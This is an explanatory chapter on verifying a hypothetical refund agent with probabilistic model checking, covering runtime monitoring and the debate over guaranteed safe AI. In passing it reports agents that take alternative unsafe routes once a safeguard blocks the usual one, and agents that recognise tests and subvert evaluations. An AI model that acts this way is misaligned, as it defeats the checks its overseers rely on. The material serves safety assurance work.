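How much detail a model needs also depends on how close the system is to its limit. The merged model of the refund agent is precise enough to confirm a limit of 40%, but confirming a limit of 10% requires separate states for the two kinds of error. Improving the agent may therefore take less work than refining the model. If the agent made an error in only 0.5% of its steps instead of 5%, and finished as often as before, the merged model's upper bound would be 4.8%, which is enough to confirm the 10% limit without separate error states.

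## From a verified model to a claim about the real system

Suppose PRISM reports that the refund agent's model satisfies `P<0.10 [ F "harm" ]`. The company would like to conclude that the real agent causes harm in fewer than 10% of its runs. That conclusion needs five premises:

| Premise | How it can fail | Best available test |
|---|---|---|
| The text describes the model its author meant | A misspelt action name | Sanity checks and a second, independent model |
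| The checker's arithmetic is sound | The solver stops too early | A method with guaranteed bounds |
| The label "harm" covers the harms that matter | The agent leaks an address, which no state represents | Comparing the label with incident reports |
| The states and transitions cover or bound what the system can do | A route to harm that nobody modelled | Replaying recorded runs through the model |
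| The probabilities hold in deployment | The users or the agent change | Later traces and run-time monitors |

A modeller can test the text and the arithmetic without observing the agent. The other premises need evidence from outside the model.

### The text and the arithmetic

The sanity checks described earlier catch many mistakes in the text. A stronger test is to have a second person write a model from the same system description, without seeing the first file, and then compare the results. This is especially useful if a language model wrote the first file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

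The arithmetic can be wrong because value iteration may stop too early. The earlier result of 8.3% instead of 9.1% would make the check `P<0.09 [ F "harm" ]` wrongly pass. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that until a few years earlier, nobody knew a reliable stopping rule, even for reachability, and all model checkers used rules without a guarantee.

Interval iteration solves this with a second series of values, which starts at 1 for every state that might reach harm and falls towards the answer while the ordinary series rises. The true value always lies between the two. According to *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019), the method needs an MDP whose equations have only one solution. If a policy can wait in a state forever, for example, a value of 1 may satisfy that state's equation, and the upper series then stays at 1 there. The checker therefore first has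 to merge the states among which a policy can stay forever.

*Sound Value Iteration* gets tighter bounds from two numbers. After k rounds, x_s(k) is the probability of having reached harm from state s, and y_s(k) is the probability that the run is still undecided. Then

```
x_s(k) + y_s(k) · l  ≤  x_s  ≤  x_s(k) + y_s(k) · u
```

where l is the smallest value of x_s(k) / (1 − y_s(k)) over all undecided states and u is the largest. The upper bound works because an undecided run cannot be in a state riskier than the riskiest one. That state's value is therefore at most x(k) plus y(k) times the same value, and solving for the value gives the ratio.

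| Rounds | Interval iteration | Sound value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% to 38.8% | 8.6% to 17.2% |
| 23 | 8.3% to 16.1% | 9.0% to 10.5% |
| 50 | 9.05% to 9.44% | 9.09% to 9.16% |

For the refund agent, interval iteration needs 63 rounds to get the bounds within 0.1 percentage points of each other, and sound value iteration needs 47. Optimistic value iteration runs the ordinary method until it seems to have converged, guesses a slightly higher value for each state, and applies the equations to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. Otherwise, optimistic value iteration tries again, which can take many attempts on difficult models.

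PRISM's switch for interval iteration is `-ii`, and Storm's switch for sound methods is `--sound`.

### Harms outside the label

The refund agent's label covers only payments to the wrong person. Suppose the agent also sends a customer's address to a stranger in 2% of the runs that finish normally. The model still returns 9.1%, but 10.9% of runs now harm someone. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the specification perfectly, but customers with valid claims would not get their money.

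A practical test is to collect incident reports about this agent and similar ones and check whether the label would have been true in each case. The test only finds kinds of harm that have already happened.

Harm to outside systems is especially hard to specify. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone could specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. A modeller can avoid part of the problem by forbidding more than necessary. For example, the label for forbidden behaviour could include every large payment made without human approval, whether or not it hurts anyone.

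### Routes that the model leaves out

Suppose the real agent occasionally sends money straight to the wrong person, without any review, and this happens with probability ε per step of work. The probability of harm is then

```
(0.01 + ε) / (0.11 + ε)
```

which reaches 10% at ε = 1/900. A missing transition that the agent takes once in 900 steps is enough to make the company's claim false.

Agents may also look for such routes when a safeguard blocks the usual one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A model that included only the blocked routes would have made the safeguard look almost perfect.

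To test coverage, the modeller can replay recorded runs and check that the model permits every step. If it permits all of 2,695 steps of work, the modeller can be 95% confident that ε is below 1/900. Recording that many steps takes about 300 runs of the refund agent, under the conditions in which the company will use it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for whole runs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, it remains right for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 20 steps, this is 98%. The refund model gives an 8% probability of harm within 20 steps, so the real probability is at most 8% + 2% = 10%. Over 1,000 steps, the formula gives only 37%, which is too low to support a useful claim. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the real system, not from checking the model.

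A conservative abstraction does not solve this problem, because if the detailed model lacks a route to harm, so does the abstraction.

### Why a confidence level cannot cover a missing variable

Suppose the company tests its reviewer on 10,000 errors, and the reviewer misses 1,000. The 95% range for the miss rate is 9.4% to 10.6%, which gives a probability of harm between 4.5% and 5.0%.

But the miss rate may depend on who wrote the refund request. Suppose the reviewer misses 5% of errors when a customer wrote the request and 55% when a customer's AI assistant did. If assistants' requests accounted for a tenth of the errors in the test, the average miss rate would be 10%, as measured. If that share rises to half, the miss rate is 30% and the probability of harm is 13.0%.

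Testing a million errors would narrow the range to between 4.7% and 4.8%, which is just as wrong. The 95% assumes that every check has the same probability of a miss. Writing S for that assumption, the test supports the statement

```
P( the range contains the true value | S ) ≥ 0.95
```

and nothing in the calculation measures how likely S is to be true. If the modeller thinks S has an 80% chance of being true, this argument supports the range with a confidence of only about 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

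The earlier tests for whether history matters could reveal the problem only if the logs contained some trace of who wrote each request.

### When the users or the agent change

Even a model with the right variables describes conditions at the time its data were collected, and those conditions can change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so developers should expect conditions to change.

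Leaving the users' decisions nondeterministic protects the claim against a new mix of known tasks, but not against a change in the agent itself.

If an agent uses a language model that another company hosts, an update can change the agent without any visible sign. Suppose a new version makes half as many errors, 2.5% per step instead of 5%, but the errors are subtler and the reviewer misses 60% of them instead of 20%. The probability of harm rises from 9.1% to 13.0%. A company that monitored only the error rate would think the agent had become safer. The reviewer's miss rate rose even though the reviewer did not change, because the rate also depends on the kinds of error the agent makes. A claim about an agent should therefore name the version of the language model, and every trace should record it. After an update, the modeller needs to collect new data on the agent and retest the reviewer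 on the new version's errors.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that testing cannot easily rule out that a system detects features unique to the test environment and uses them to subvert the evaluation. In a Markov model, "the agent believes this is a test" would be a state variable. If it is true in every test trace, the traces contain no data on how the agent behaves when it is false, so each of the agent's probabilities in that case can only be bounded between 0 and 1.

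Traces from real use can help if the agent cannot tell recorded runs from unrecorded ones. Otherwise it is safer to leave the agent's actions unspecified in the model and rely on safeguards. For example, if the reviewer misses 20% of the refund agent's errors and the company shuts the agent down after the first one the reviewer catches, the probability of harm is at most 20%, however often the agent makes errors. Deliberate errors are probably harder to spot, and if the reviewer misses half of them, the bound rises to 50%.

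### How much error the claim can tolerate

Sensitivity analysis measures how the result changes when an input is wrong. If the refund agent has an error probability p per step, a completion probability f and a miss rate m, the probability of harm is p·m / (f + p·m).

| Input | Value in the model | Change in risk if the input is one point higher | Value at which the risk reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
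| Error probability p | 5% | +1.6 points | 5.6% |
| Miss rate m | 20% | +0.4 points | 22.2% |
| Completion probability f | 10% | −0.8 points | 9.0% |

The last column is the most useful for a safety claim because the modeller can compare its values with the range consistent with the data. For example, the earlier test with 100 errors is consistent with miss rates well above 22.2%.

Changing one input at a time can make the system look safer than it is. Any one of the three inputs could be 5% worse than in the model, relative to its own value, without breaking the limit. If all three are 5% worse together, the risk is 10.4%, which breaks it. An interval model avoids this problem by varying all the inputs at once.

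For larger models, a modeller can get the same information from PRISM's experiments or from a formula produced by parametric model checking. Sensitivity analysis covers only inputs that appear in the model, but a modeller can add a suspected omission as a new input, such as the probability ε of an unreviewed payment.

### Testing predictions on later traces

A modeller can also keep some traces out of the estimation and test the model's predictions on them. The most recent traces are the best ones to hold out, because a random selection would come from the same period and users as the rest and could not reveal a change over time.

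With a 9.1% probability of harm, the refund model predicts about 18 harmful runs in 200, though the count would usually vary between 11 and 27 by chance. A count of 35 would show that something is wrong. But if the true probability had risen to 13.0%, as it did after the update in the last example, the count would still fall between 11 and 27 more than half the time.

Intermediate events provide more data. In the same 200 runs, the model predicts about 91 errors, but the new version would make only about 43. Chance could hardly explain this difference, so the old model no longer applies, even though making fewer errors looks like an improvement.

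### Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs

The cruise-control study described earlier assumed that a driver never uses both pedals at once. To check this in operation, Ferrando and colleagues write the assumption as a trace expression, a formal description of the permitted sequences of events. From this expression, their software generates both the environment for the model checker and a monitor that observes the real events. After each event, the monitor updates the expression to describe which events may come next. If an event does not fit, the monitor reports an error.

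If an error occurs during testing, the developers revise the assumption, verify the agent again and repeat the test. After deployment, the monitor can hand control to a human or a fail-safe system. Because the proof and the monitor use the same description, the monitor tests the assumption that the proof relies on.

Trace expressions are difficult to write. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021), Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues therefore added a simpler language for the assumptions and a compiler that translates it into trace expressions. They applied the new version to the cruise control and to a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity.

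A single event can refute the assumption that a driver never uses both pedals, but an assumption about a frequency takes more evidence to refute. Suppose the refund model assumes that half of all tasks are novel, and the company wants to detect a rise to 80%. A standard method, the CUSUM test, keeps a score that starts at 1. Each novel task multiplies the score by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each routine task multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the score falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1. If the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1,000, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 tasks apart, as long as the share stays at one half and the tasks are independent. If the share rises to 80%, the alarm comes after fewer than 39 tasks on average.

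Such monitors only detect changes in what they can observe. This one would miss a new kind of fraud that looks like a routine task. An alarm can also come too late, either because the agent has been operating outside the verified conditions for some time or because the event that triggers the alarm is itself dangerous.

### A model with a confidence level for a new environment

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, the 2025 study by Peper and colleagues mentioned earlier, tries to calculate how likely a verified model is to still apply somewhere else. The method has three steps.

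1. **Abstraction.** The researchers divide the system's possible states into cells and collect position estimates from the vision system in each cell. Clopper–Pearson ranges for the probability of each estimate give an interval MDP. The controller and the laws of motion are known, so a program calculates which cells the system can move to.
2. **Verification.** PRISM computes the lowest probability of a safe run that the ranges allow.
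3. **Validation.** The researchers collect true and estimated states in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new error rates lie within the old ranges.

In the original test, the refund agent's reviewer missed 20 of 100 errors, which gave a range of 12.7% to 29.2% for its miss rate. To validate this range in a new environment, the method starts with one imaginary miss and one imaginary catch, as in Laplace smoothing, and adds the new observations to get a probability distribution over possible miss rates. If the reviewer again misses 20 of 100 errors, the probability that the new miss rate is within the old range is 96%. If it misses 30, that probability is about 40%. Peper and colleagues do this for every cell, with many possible estimates instead of two outcomes, and take the median over all cells as the confidence for the whole system.

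Their first case study is a simulated agent that must get within 2 units of a target in fewer than 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The agent knows its own position but has only a noisy estimate of the target's. The model has 576 cells, with 200 estimates collected in each, and about 16,000 transitions. Building it took about two minutes. At a confidence setting of 95%, PRISM computed a lower bound on the probability of success of 69% from the far corner and 84% from the closest starting point tested.

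The researchers then shifted the estimates by a fixed distance to imitate new environments, and collected 1,000 runs in each:

| Environment | Successful runs | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted by 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| Shifted by 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| Shifted by 2.80 | 9.2% | 0% |
| Shifted by 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

Six other shifts between 2.47 and 2.90 also gave 0%. The method therefore distinguished every changed environment from the unchanged one, but these were easy cases. The study excluded shifts between 0 and 2.45 because the researchers could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. At 2.45, the agent already fails half the time, so counting failures would also reveal the change. Detecting a change before failures become common would be more useful, but the experiment does not show whether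 the method can do this.

The study's theorem about new environments applies to its most conservative confidence calculation, not to the median. With a median of 70%, the model could still be wrong in almost half the cells. The whole model applies only if every cell fits, and even if each of 576 independent cells had a 99% probability of fitting, the probability that all of them fit would be only 0.3%. Some cells matter more than others, though, and the researchers suggest concentrating on the states that the system visits most.

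The 95% setting has a similar problem. As printed, the algorithm divides the permitted error among the possible estimates within a cell but not among the cells, so some of the 576 cells will probably have a wrong range. The program also calculates movements only from the corners of each cell, so it can miss a different action that the controller would choose in the middle. Even so, the models covered all the real runs in the researchers' tests.

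Wider ranges make it more likely that the model applies to new data, but they lower the guaranteed probability of success. The size of the cells matters too:

| Cell width | Guaranteed success | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 46.4% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 45.0% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 31.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 40.6% |

The result in the last row is much better than the 69% to 84% reported for cells of the same width, so the two tests presumably used different starting points or settings.

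The second case study is the car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, now with a neural network that estimates its position from noisy images. This model has 1,008 cells, 100 observations per cell and about 23,000 transitions, and took about five minutes to build. PRISM guaranteed a 99.91% probability of reaching the top within 200 steps from two starting states. In both, the car was already close to the top and moving towards it at or near full speed, so the result is little evidence about how the car handles the difficult part of the climb. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's most obvious limitation.

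### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use this kind of argument for much more powerful AI. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that testing alone is too weak. For instance, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release.

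"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no explicit model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. A PRISM model that experts have fully audited would be roughly at level 3.

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce a 50% risk of failure only to about 40%.

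Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that researchers would have to simulate years of a human body's life to predict whether a new virus is dangerous, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect proof, a user could not tell whether the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they reach over a connection, is the one the proof describes. The refund agent has this problem whenever its provider changes the language model.

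Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and gave three replies:

- **The model can include its own uncertainty.** Ranges and nondeterministic choices do this, but only for uncertainties that somebody has thought of, and the resulting bounds may be too wide to use.
- **An AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible.** This does not show that people could write such a model down and audit it. An attacker also needs only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover all of them.
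- **Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.** This is a good reason to build models, but it does not show that they can support strong guarantees.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann writes that the approach does not promise complete safety and that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, to show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating the whole body.

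Ammann also proposes a remedy for late alarms. At each step, the system checks whether a simple backup controller could bring it back to safety after the next two steps. If not, it switches to the backup. This means the complicated AI needs a guarantee for only a short time, but the check still depends on a correct model of those steps.

These replies did not convince Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had criticised the approach in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, calling the biological modelling far beyond current science. In a comment on Ammann's essay, he objects that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He supports run-time monitoring but asks why anyone with a real guarantee would need it, and says he would like to see a demonstration.

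The disagreement is smaller for systems that engineers can design to be verifiable. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences from an approved list. Its designers would have to prove that it follows the list, and a biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe. Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

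Safeguarded AI, a project of the British research agency ARIA and the main programme based on these ideas, has since moved in this direction. It originally planned to develop specialised AI for the task, but cancelled that part and put more money into tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

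The programme's revised plan (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) also drops the original aim of building agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with secure software. Ammann expects AI to write proofs at a much larger scale, so people would need to audit specifications and assumptions most carefully. The plan also includes run-time monitors that compare observations with the model of the environment.

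This partly supports Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with models. Ammann expects AI to help with models too, by suggesting changes and finding counterexamples while people check the result. For software, the code provides much of the model. The plan's later applications, such as power grids and clinical trials, will also need evidence that their models cover what can happen and that the probabilities still hold, and a faster theorem prover cannot supply that evidence.
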